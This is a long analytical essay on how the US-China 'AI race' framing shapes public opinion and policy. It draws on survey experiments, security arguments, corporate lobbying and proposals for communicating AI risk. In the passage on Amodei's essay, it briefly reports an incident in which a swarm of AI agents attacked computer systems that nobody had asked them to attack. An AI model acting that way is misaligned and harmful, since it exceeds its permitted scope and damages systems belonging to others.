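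People who were more worried about the risks of AI tended to be slightly more favourable to military AI. The risks included unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, the manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence. A person three points more worried about them would be only 0.3 points more favourable. Still, someone who hopes that warnings about AI will make the public demand restraint everywhere should find even a small link in this direction troubling.

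Jungherr and colleagues offer two explanations. People who think AI is dangerous may also think that other countries are building military AI and that their own can't afford to do without it. Or people who see both great risks and great benefits may simply regard AI as important. The survey can't settle which is right, because it measured everything once and at the same time. (Some people also tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts to them, which would make risks and support rise together.)

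Other results in the same survey only partly fit the idea that fear of rivals drives support for military AI. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were more favourable to military AI, as one would expect with a war nearby. But trust in China made no clear difference anywhere, including the United States and Taiwan. People with more confidence in international rules were also more favourable to military AI, although they should feel less need for it.

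### The 2019 arms-race experiment

The experiment that comes closest to testing whether race messages persuade people dates from early in the public debate on AI. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, of a research group then at Oxford University, published the results in January 2019 in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*.

Everyone in the experiment first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The United States and China, the text went on, were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. A randomly chosen control group read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

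| Article | Argument | Person quoted | Clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalist | America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official | None |
| Risk of war | The arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely | Elon Musk | 27% less agreement with military investment |
| Common humanity | The arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and AI should serve all people | Stephen Hawking | None |

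Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. Cooperation could mean joint research or common safety standards.

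On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so support for more military investment was almost unrelated to support for cooperation. Both statements named a downside, which makes the result better evidence that people can want both than answers to questions that mention no downsides.

Only the article on the risk of war clearly changed readers' answers. GovAI reports that people who read it agreed 27 per cent less with military investment, which may not mean 27 percentage points. They were also more likely than other groups to see the two policies as incompatible. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that warnings about an arms race need to explain the trade-off, because many people don't otherwise see it.

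The control group also read the opening text about an arms race, so the experiment does not establish that "stay ahead of China" persuades nobody. Suppose that 40 per cent of people would normally support more military investment, and that the opening text raises this to 50 per cent. If the nationalist article adds nothing further, the experiment finds no effect, even though talk of a race has won over one person in ten. In the weighted-sum model of opinion, everyone was already thinking about the rivalry before reading the article.

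The result for the common-humanity article is also hard to interpret. It made the same claim about war as the article that worked, but with a different speaker and an appeal to the good of all people. The appeal may have weakened the warning, readers may have found Musk more persuasive than Hawking, or the two articles may have worked about equally well, with only one happening to reach statistical significance. Three articles and two statements made six tests. If the tests were independent and no article had any effect, there would still be about a 26 per cent chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 per cent level.

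The same study includes an early measure of who people thought was ahead, in which some respondents rated American AI research against that of other industrialised countries and others rated China's. Forty-six per cent rated American research above average or best in the world, and 52 per cent rated Chinese research that highly. The impression that China is doing at least as well as America therefore predates DeepSeek, and it has persisted despite years of official talk about American dominance.

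### Newer experiments

Later researchers have mostly tested messages about AI's effects or about other countries' weapons. Messages about AI's effects can change what people want from government even when they mention no rival. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), some Americans learned how political campaigns use AI to deceive voters. Thirty-eight per cent of them supported a complete stop to AI development and use, compared with 29 per cent of a control group. They also gave safety a higher priority relative to innovation. Support for stopping AI also rose in a further experiment.

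In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans texts that presented AI as good or bad for the environment. The positive text made people less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI.

The length and detail of a message probably matter. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) compared a single sentence describing AI as social progress with one describing it as a Pandora's box. The optimistic sentence produced slightly more support for AI. A sentence that only asserts danger gives people much less to think about than an account of what a campaign did to voters.

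These experiments show that people respond to a message about outcomes, but not that they respond more than they would to a message about rank. The harms, such as the deception of voters, were also easy to picture and affected Americans. A shared-outcome message about AI requires people to care about the world as a whole, which may be harder.

People seem to want to catch up when foreign countries are ahead in weapons. Gallup asked Americans whether their country should develop autonomous weapons that use AI, and 39 per cent said yes while 48 per cent said no. When asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53 per cent said yes and 32 per cent said no. Fear could plausibly explain the change, since Vigers and Lall also report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 87 per cent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments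 would use AI to attack the United States within twenty years.

That comparison rests on two questions in a survey, not on randomly assigned groups, and people may have felt that the second question invited a different answer. *AI on the Battlefield?* reports a randomised experiment with 2,500 American respondents. Those who learned that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons became more supportive of having them, but learning this made no difference to their support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

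The researchers take this as evidence that security concerns can override people's objections to such weapons. But support rose whether the countries developing them were allies or rivals. Americans don't expect their allies to attack them, so fear of attack can't be the whole reason. People may dislike being behind anyone, which would be a positional preference. They may also reason that a weapon can't be so terrible if friendly democracies are building it. An experiment that told people an ally was developing a harmless but prestigious technology could help separate these explanations, since nobody would need reassurance that the technology was acceptable.

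Public support for autonomous weapons may depend less on who the enemy is than on what the weapons might do. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a preregistered experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Telling people that the opponent was a terrorist group rather than an aggressive state had no significant effect on their support. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets did affect it, and in much the same way in all four countries.

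None of these studies compared a race message and a shared-outcome message with a control group that heard neither, so they can't show that "we must stay ahead" persuades more people than "this must go well for everyone". The popularity of leadership in polls doesn't show this either, because a message can be popular without changing anyone's opinion.

The experiments suggest that a listener may come away from a speech about the AI race wanting more defence spending and still want a treaty. News of foreign weapons raised support for American ones without reducing support for international limits, and participants in Zhang and Dafoe's study saw little conflict between military investment and cooperation with China. The speech would turn the listener against the treaty only if she were convinced that the treaty itself would make America lose its lead.

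## Security fears and commercial interests as other explanations

Security fears and commercial interests could explain the framing of AI as a race, as could zero-sum beliefs. Someone who hears a speech about the AI race and decides that America must win may hold a zero-sum belief, but she may also have judged correctly that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. The speaker may own shares in a company that would profit if she agreed.

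### The psychological argument, premise by premise

The argument has four premises:

1. Many people hold zero-sum beliefs or positional preferences.
2. The race frame fits these beliefs and preferences.
3. A message is more persuasive if it fits what people already believe or want.
4. Publics and leaders whom the race frame has persuaded then favour racing.

There is good evidence that many people have zero-sum beliefs and positional preferences, but it concerns money, social groups and trade. Applying it to AI is an inference, and a doubtful one for AI safety, where rank seems to matter little.

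The race frame fits an instrumental concern for position at least as well as it seems to fit a positional preference. "Whoever wins AI wins" describes a contest with one winner, but people can care who wins because they fear what the winner will do. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), writes that many American policymakers and think tanks treat AI competition as zero-sum because they expect the first country with AGI to use it for strategic gain, which is a fear of this kind.

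No study has directly tested whether messages about AI persuade people more when they fit those people's existing beliefs. Yeung and Quek's trade experiment comes closest. Nationalists in it reacted more strongly than others to news that China would gain more, but nationalism is not the same as a zero-sum belief. A direct test would measure people's beliefs, then some weeks later give them a race text, a shared-outcome text or neither. If the premise is true, the race text should move zero-sum thinkers most. The premise could easily be false, because a message can't change people's views much if they already agree with it. If 80 per cent of zero-sum thinkers already want to race, the race text can convert at most the other 20 per cent.

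The link between public persuasion and policy is also weak. Most Americans want the US to lead in AI and also want safety rules. In an Associated Press-NORC poll that josefely (2026) quotes in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Some of the 64 per cent may still oppose the US slowing down alone, but the poll shows little public demand for faster development. If the government races anyway, it probably has other reasons. No experiment has tested how these motives affect leaders' decisions about AI.

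All four premises are less likely to be true together than any one of them is alone. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 41 per cent (0.8⁴). If the untested premise about persuasion had only a 50 per cent chance, the figure would be 26 per cent. The conclusion could still be true for other reasons, such as fear.

### If a lead could decide a war

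A government may want a lead in AI because it could decide a war, even without any psychological bias. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest case of this kind in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*.

Aschenbrenner starts from the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war took 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a country two or three years ahead would have the same advantage the coalition had.

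He thinks that nuclear weapons might not protect the country that is behind. Better sensors could find its submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

Aschenbrenner writes that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, but finds its record alarming. His argument doesn't depend on this, since even a small chance of enormous damage is a reason to prevent a Chinese lead. He also proposes that once America has clearly won, it should share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with China and promise not to interfere in its affairs. Someone who thought every Chinese gain was an American loss would not make that offer.

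The lead is also meant to make AI safer. A country two years ahead could spend six months checking that it can control its systems and still finish first, while a country two months ahead could not. Aschenbrenner sees little hope for a treaty before the race is decided. In the 1980s the superpowers could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win outright by cheating on a treaty.

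Dario Amodei of Anthropic shares this view of China but wants AI companies to slow down. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposes that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

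Amodei would have American AI companies slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he warns that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if those projects avoided disaster, he argues, China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. With a lead of nine months, American companies could spend nine months on safety, but a tenth month would let China pass them. Amodei also asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Withholding them would lengthen the lead and so the time available for safety.

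Both Amodei and President Trump want America to stay ahead, but Amodei would use up some of the lead to make AI safer, while Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted to keep it. Someone who values a lead only as protection should be willing to trade part of it for other protection. Someone who values being ahead for its own sake would be more reluctant. (Trump's answer also fits a belief that a slowdown wouldn't make anyone safer.)

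### Whether racing would make anyone safer

Most critics of the security case accept that a Chinese lead could be dangerous, but dispute that racing is a good way to prevent it.

America might lose an AI race. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think spying would make any lead short-lived. If China could copy an American breakthrough within three months, a two-year lead would in practice last three months, which is too short for six months of safety work. Aschenbrenner agrees that American laboratories are easy to steal from, which is why he wants to secure them. His argument depends heavily on whether they can be secured.

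The military advantage might also be smaller than he expects. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even from superintelligence. Bauschard asks what a country would lead in. A better language model doesn't produce drones by itself, since people still have to find the minerals, build the factories and train the soldiers.

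Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it would obey China. This objection is weaker, because the passage Bauschard quotes covers both possibilities. Amodei thinks Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI, and fears military domination if they keep control.

Racing for a lead in AI could start the war that the lead was supposed to prevent. A government that sees a rival about to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack while it still can. A more decisive lead would therefore give China more reason to stop the United States from gaining it, as well as giving the United States more reason to want it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would go to war over research that looks harmless, since both have nuclear weapons. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the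 Cuban missile crisis, and that many of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which the two countries might fight over anyway. Aschenbrenner himself expects a tremendous temptation to strike first.

Finally, a lead improves safety only if the leading country uses it for that purpose. Rendall and colleagues say that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power in America. A race would also leave less time for safety research and make it harder for the two countries to collaborate on it. Aschenbrenner agrees that a close race would be extremely dangerous, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether America can get far enough ahead to avoid one.

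None of this makes the fear irrational. A person could reject Aschenbrenner's plan and still want her country to be ahead because she fears what China might do.

### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

The security case is stronger if China is trying to build superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, calls the story that China is doing so a dangerous fiction and says people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted nearly all of it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an earlier passage in which he argues that the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in America.

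*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, gives the evidence. China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national plan for AI, aims to spread the technology through industry, with economic growth and an ageing population as the most urgent concerns. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 says only that China will explore ways of developing general AI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious attempt to build AGI would probably require.

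Chinese companies also spend much less. The AI developer Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think an AI would need a body that can act in the physical world.

Some evidence supports the other side. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models (Zimmermann, 2026, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*). The same month, Anthropic said that Chinese companies were catching up quickly through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Distillation may let companies follow a leader cheaply, but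 it is less clear that it would let them overtake one.

The sides in this dispute are partly answering different questions. Government plans are good evidence of what Chinese officials say they want, and Kimi K3 is good evidence of what a Chinese company can do. Neither settles what the government would do if it came to believe that superintelligence was near. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that China would start racing once its leaders understood what was at stake. Evidence that it hasn't started yet doesn't refute him, but it weakens the claim that America must hurry because China is already hurrying.

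His prediction could also come true because Americans act on it. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if the story becomes widely accepted. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a June 2026 series of essays from Cambridge University with the same warning. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the first line of America's AI Action Plan, which refers to a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

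The reaction to Amodei's essay is a more recent example. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America wants "technological hegemony in AI", and that the policy observer Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept an agreement to slow AI that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks America would have to threaten to restrict trade to get a deal that binds both countries. Amodei treats the American lead as a safety margin, but the Chinese government has its own reasons to fear that lead.

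### Who promoted the race story

Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traced the story's promoters in a 2026 paper, *When the Chips Are Down*. They found technology companies and investors using it for many different purposes. Transformer, where Hashim is the editor, gives these examples among others:

| Year | Speaker | Claim about China | What it supported |
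|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding for OpenAI |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Limits on technology such as facial recognition would put America behind | Less regulation |
| 2024 | A website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for | A Californian bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeating compulsory safety tests |
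| 2025 | OpenAI | American AI must prevail over Chinese AI | More data centres, government use of AI and looser copyright rules |

An official who looked into Altman's claim concluded that it was a sales pitch. OpenAI's 2025 proposals to the government mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every recommendation. Companies that sell to the armed forces made the argument too. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a committee of Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as America. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022.

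The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, finds the same argument in disputes over competition law, privacy and state support for AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses often spoke of hostile competition between countries and presented free development of AI as a way to protect American values. Several senators then made the same connection. By May 2025, when Altman testified again, senators of both parties raised competition with China without prompting. Abiri quotes the Republican Ted Cruz saying that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell saying "we want to win against China".

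The clearest sign of commercial interest is the argument over chip exports. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls export controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, whose models compete with Chinese ones and which doesn't sell chips, wants tighter controls. In a 2026 statement on how the competition might look by 2028, Anthropic says democracies must lead and should not waste their advantage in computing power. Both companies want America to win, but they draw opposite conclusions about export controls, and each conclusion suits the company's business.

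This evidence is limited because a list of examples can't show how often companies used other arguments, such as those about jobs or medicine, and because people tend to work for and invest in what they believe in. After publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He now profits if people act on his forecast, but someone who sincerely believed it would make the same investments.

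Nor did the story begin with companies alone. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defence circles noticed immediately. The Biden administration's chip controls owed a good deal to officials and researchers who feared that whichever country built AGI first would dominate for good. Some came from research centres with funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, and had no obvious commercial motive. (Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has close links to Anthropic. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.)

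### What the companies say in reply

Companies that make race arguments usually reply that the danger is real and that the policies they favor would reduce it. David Sacks, as the White House's adviser on AI, defended Nvidia's position by arguing that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. This security argument might be right even though selling the chips would also make Nvidia richer.

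Amodei replies to the charge that talk of danger is hype, or an attempt to get rules written in Anthropic's favour. He says the company has tried to put "prudence over profit", citing as evidence that it will admit outside evaluators whether or not its competitors do. In June 2026 he had called for binding rules on the most powerful AI, modelled on those for aircraft, and listed state AI transparency laws that Anthropic had supported. A company that used China only as an excuse to avoid regulation would not ask for such rules.

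Amodei's position has changed. After DeepSeek's early successes, he told ChinaTalk that a common argument against AI legislation, that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, was "absolutely correct". But he added that strong evidence of danger would change the incentives, and he now thinks such evidence exists. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a follow-up from December in which Amodei proposes a legal speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

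A company that asks for regulation may still be acting out of self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. Strict rules can also cost a small competitor more than a large one. Xiao Qian, commenting on the September essay, pointed out that a ban on selling chips to China would hurt some of Anthropic's rivals. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but argues that nobody should have to rely on it, and that the industry shouldn't regulate itself.

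One way to judge a security argument is to ask whether the speaker worries most about what would most affect the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the safety measures being proposed would affect the race by 1 or 2 per cent. If that meant losing 2 per cent of America's computing power, the advantage would fall from 10 to 9.8, while chip sales that doubled China's computing power would cut it to 5. These are rough figures from a writer who favours safety rules. But if they are anywhere near right, someone who opposes safety tests because of China while supporting large chip sales to China needs a further theory, such as Sacks's, to explain how the two positions fit together.

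### How the explanations work together

Lobbyists choose arguments that work. Suppose an AI company wants to defeat a law on safety testing. It could tell senators that the law would reduce its profits, delay new medicines, or help China. If these arguments would persuade 2, 10 and 20 senators respectively, the company will talk about China, whether or not it cares about China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that people in Washington know they can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

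The company's interest explains why senators hear the argument about China so often, but not why it wins twenty votes when the argument about profits wins two. It can do so only if senators already fear China, want America to be first or believe that China's gain is America's loss, or if they think their voters do.

The effect of lobbying depends on how many people are inclined to agree, so it is a mistake to ask what percentage of the race story is due to lobbying. Suppose officials alone would have brought the argument to 30 senators, lobbying raises this to 60, and a third of those who hear it agree. Lobbying has then doubled the number persuaded, from 10 to 20. If nobody had been inclined to agree, it would have persuaded no one. Reducing either the lobbying or the fear would reduce the number persuaded.

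The explanations do make different predictions in some situations:

| Situation | Fear of a rival | Commercial interest | Positional preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly country takes the lead in AI | Little concern | Concern if it costs sales | Concern |
| A rule protects the national lead but costs the speaker's company money | Support | Opposition | Support |
| Inspectors confirm that China can't use its AI to attack | Concern falls | The company looks for another argument | Concern remains |

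Chip controls protect America's lead at Nvidia's expense, and Nvidia opposes them, as its commercial interests would suggest. Anthropic's support for them is weaker evidence of its motives, because the controls hurt its competitors and do little harm to its own business. A better test would be a treaty with reliable inspections that made AI safer in both countries but let Chinese companies sell their models freely in America. Anthropic should accept such a treaty if its main motive is security, but would find reasons to refuse if it mainly wanted to keep out competitors.

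The American government's behaviour doesn't fit any one explanation neatly. It has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government is not consistently racing. A government that feared a Chinese lead above all would hardly loosen the controls unless it accepted Sacks's theory, nor would one that wanted above all to be far ahead.

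Most voters have no AI company to protect, so an experiment could separate their motives more easily. Researchers could tell randomly chosen groups that either China or Canada had taken the lead in either military AI or AI for medicine, and that Americans would be no poorer as a result. People who fear a rival should object strongly only to China's lead in military AI, while people with a positional preference should object to all four scenarios. Zero-sum thinkers might also object to all four, but they should tend to disbelieve that Americans would be no poorer, so the researchers would need to ask whether people believed it.

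## Communicating AI risk to people who care who is ahead

Anyone who warns the public about AI will often be speaking to people who also want their country to lead. She can try to change how they see the race, or make her case in terms of it. Four strategies address different motives, and little of the evidence for them comes from research on AI:

| Strategy | Motive it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
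| Show that both sides can gain | Zero-sum belief | Inferred from trade, purchases and negotiation |
| Stress losses that reach every side | Any of them, if the loss is worse than coming second | Partly tested on AI, in one experiment |
| Compete over something else, such as safety | Positional preference | Inferred from research on status and consumer goods |
| Argue that racing weakens one's own side | Instrumental concern for position, positional preference | Argument and history, with no experiments |

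### Showing that both sides can gain

Zero-sum beliefs seem to weaken when people think beyond the first exchange. Davidai and Tepper describe research in which prompting people to consider how firms and customers affect each other over repeated dealings weakened their belief that companies profit at society's expense. In a working paper on trade, Johnson, Zhang and Keil found a similar change when people considered that money spent on imports comes back as investment and purchases.

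Negotiators who know they must explain their judgements are also less likely to assume that the other side's gain is their loss. So are people who negotiate with several parties rather than one, probably because they have to think about what each party wants. A speaker on AI could ask an audience how exactly a Chinese advance would hurt them, and could discuss countries other than the United States and China. Both suggestions are inferences from bargaining experiments. Davidai and Tepper call for research on methods that have lasting effects and work on a large scale.

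A speaker might say, "If a Chinese lab uses AI to find a cancer drug, your doctor could prescribe it too." The sentence is short because length is a handicap. "Imports hurt the economy" takes four words, while Davidai and Tepper need about twenty to explain how imports help it. They suspect that zero-sum ideas spread more easily for this reason. A zero-sum relationship is also easier to picture, as a seesaw, than mutual gain is.

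This strategy fails if the speaker claims too much. Military superiority is zero-sum, so a listener thinking about drones will stop believing someone who says that no aspect of AI is zero-sum. Even a successful correction may not change what people want from government. Balietti and Marino-Fages's experiment shifted zero-sum beliefs without clearly shifting opinions on policy.

Telling Americans that their country has the advantage over China also makes their beliefs less zero-sum, but it is a poor basis for a warning about AI. It works only while people believe the US is ahead, and it encourages them to keep checking which country is ahead.

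### Losses that reach every side

A warning about shared losses describes an outcome that is worse than coming second, and people can accept it while still wanting to be ahead. In the race models, this lowers enmity, whatever the motive behind it, without any increase in trust.

A warning that a disaster would hurt both countries should work less well on people with strong positional preferences. Under the formula used earlier, *a* − *g* × *b*, a disaster in which each country loses 20 is worth −20 + 20*g*. Someone with a degree of positionality of 0.4 counts it as a loss of 12, and someone who cares only about the gap counts it as no loss at all. Few people are likely to reason this way about their own safety, though, because safety is one of the things they compare least with others.

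Zhang and Dafoe ran the only direct test on the AI race. One of their two warnings about catastrophic war clearly reduced support for military investment in AI.

In November 2026, leaders in London, Washington and Beijing all said that humans must stay in control of AI, but they meant different things by this. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", after which AI might improve itself in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), which sets out the speech, does not mention which country is ahead. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent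 checks on developers, and use of AI for the public good.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that this had "nothing to do with competition" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

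*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), an account by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, emphasises a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". In the agency's Chinese-language report, Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. That report doesn't mention military decisions. In it, Trump names "super intelligence", alongside farm products and energy, as a subject for closer cooperation.

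| Account | What humans must control | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| British | AI systems, especially any that could improve themselves | Independent experts |
| American | Military decisions that use AI | Not stated |
| Chinese | AI in general | Not stated |

Bessent's remark resembles Xiao's advice to separate governing risks from competing over capabilities. The remark may be a useful model for speakers, because a listener can accept it and still want to win. But someone can also use the separation as a reason not to restrain the competition. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Washington tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

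Chinese commentators had made the argument about shared losses more bluntly in September. Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, carries the summary "No winner can escape AI risks." In it, an analyst says that the United States will not hold back China's progress, and a professor objects to any use of AI governance to lock in existing advantages. An American who fears China could easily read this as a rival asking America to slow down.

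The speaker's position may matter as much as the argument. Britain has little prospect of leading the world in AI, so Burnham gives up less by calling for limits than an American president would. Nobody appears to have tested whether audiences discount a warning when the speaker has less to lose, though an experiment could test this by attributing the same text to different speakers.

Talk of losses can also encourage zero-sum beliefs because, as Davidai and Tepper note, a focus on losses feels threatening and makes resources seem scarce. The effect probably depends on who seems to be causing the loss. Burnham mentioned a recent cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry that AI tools seem to have assisted. Because someone carried out the attack, this example may leave listeners looking for an enemy. An accident that spreads across borders fits the argument better: "If an AI gets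 out of its makers' control, it can hurt us whichever country built it."

### Changing what the contest is about

A speaker can accept that her audience wants to win and offer them a different contest. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, an essay by Klaassen, McDonald and Burrows (2026) for the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, keeps the words "win" and "race" but argues that the winner will be the country that puts AI to use throughout its economy, rather than the one with the best model. The essay says this requires people to trust the technology, and cites a 2025 survey in which 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States. It therefore recommends outside evaluation, deliberate attempts to make systems fail before release, and help for workers who lose out.

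This strategy suits people who want rank for its own sake, because they can keep pursuing it. It would also produce a much better kind of race. If China responded to safer American systems by making its own safer still, Americans would benefit despite falling behind.

The evidence on whether the chance to lead in safety would persuade anyone is indirect and mixed. Countries sometimes seek status in new fields, as the Soviet Union did under Gorbachev. But if people care less about rank in safety than in almost anything else, the chance to come first in it won't motivate them much. Publishing test results might make it more attractive, since people compare themselves mostly on things that others can see.

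A company can also use "Lead on safety" to justify building faster, by arguing that careless developers will set the standard unless the most careful one has the most advanced model. Much of the case for an American lead already has this form. It is harder to justify speed with a slogan that sets a condition, such as "America should be the first country where no powerful AI goes on sale until outsiders have tested it." A company could still rush to build such a system, but it couldn't claim to be winning by releasing it before outsiders had tested it.

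Encouraging countries to compete on public trust in AI is riskier than encouraging them to compete on safety, because a government can raise trust without making AI safer. An advertising campaign might raise America's 32 per cent more cheaply than safety tests would. Nor does the high figure for China show that Chinese AI is safer. Klaassen and colleagues attribute it partly to decades in which technology visibly improved daily life, and they mention a survey in which elite Chinese students ranked AI that doesn't follow human aims last among existential risks.

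The essay may also alarm the people it is meant to persuade. It says China could already be years ahead in using AI, and threat is one of the main causes of zero-sum belief. Some readers may conclude that America needs to race in two contests instead of one.

### Arguing that racing weakens one's own side

Someone who wants her country to be ahead, whether from fear or pride, has a reason to oppose racing if it would leave the country further behind. Racing could do this in several ways.

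The rival might respond to restrictions by becoming stronger. Edemilson Paraná argues in Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) that American restrictions strengthen China's efforts to do without American technology, and that Chinese advances then convince Washington that it needs more restrictions. Beijing Review is a Chinese state magazine with an obvious interest in this conclusion. But the survey experiments in China by Steinberg and Tan support part of the argument, since participants became less willing to cooperate on technology after reading about American restrictions.

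The public might also turn against AI. Klaassen and colleagues argue that people who doubt its safety will resist using it, so a country that skips precautions ends up with better models but benefits less from them.

Xiao warns that when trust is low, one government could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate strike, and that the speed of AI would leave little time to check. A country that rushes an unreliable system into service could therefore endanger itself.

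A speaker could say: "If we rush out AI that fails, we hand our rivals the lead." No one seems to have tested a message like this. Its main weakness is that it makes the case for caution depend on a forecast about the ranking. Suppose that racing adds 6 months to a country's lead if all goes well, but that an accident would set the country back 24 months. If the chance of an accident is *p*, the expected change in the lead is

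6 × (1 − *p*) − 24 × *p* = 6 − 30*p*.

Racing reduces the expected lead only when *p*, the chance of a serious accident, is above 20 per cent. A listener who puts it at 10 per cent should conclude that racing increases the expected lead, though she might find that risk unacceptable on other grounds. The calculation leaves out the people whom the accident would harm. A speaker who uses this argument needs to mention them too, or she may win over an audience that will favour racing if the estimated risk falls below 20 per cent.

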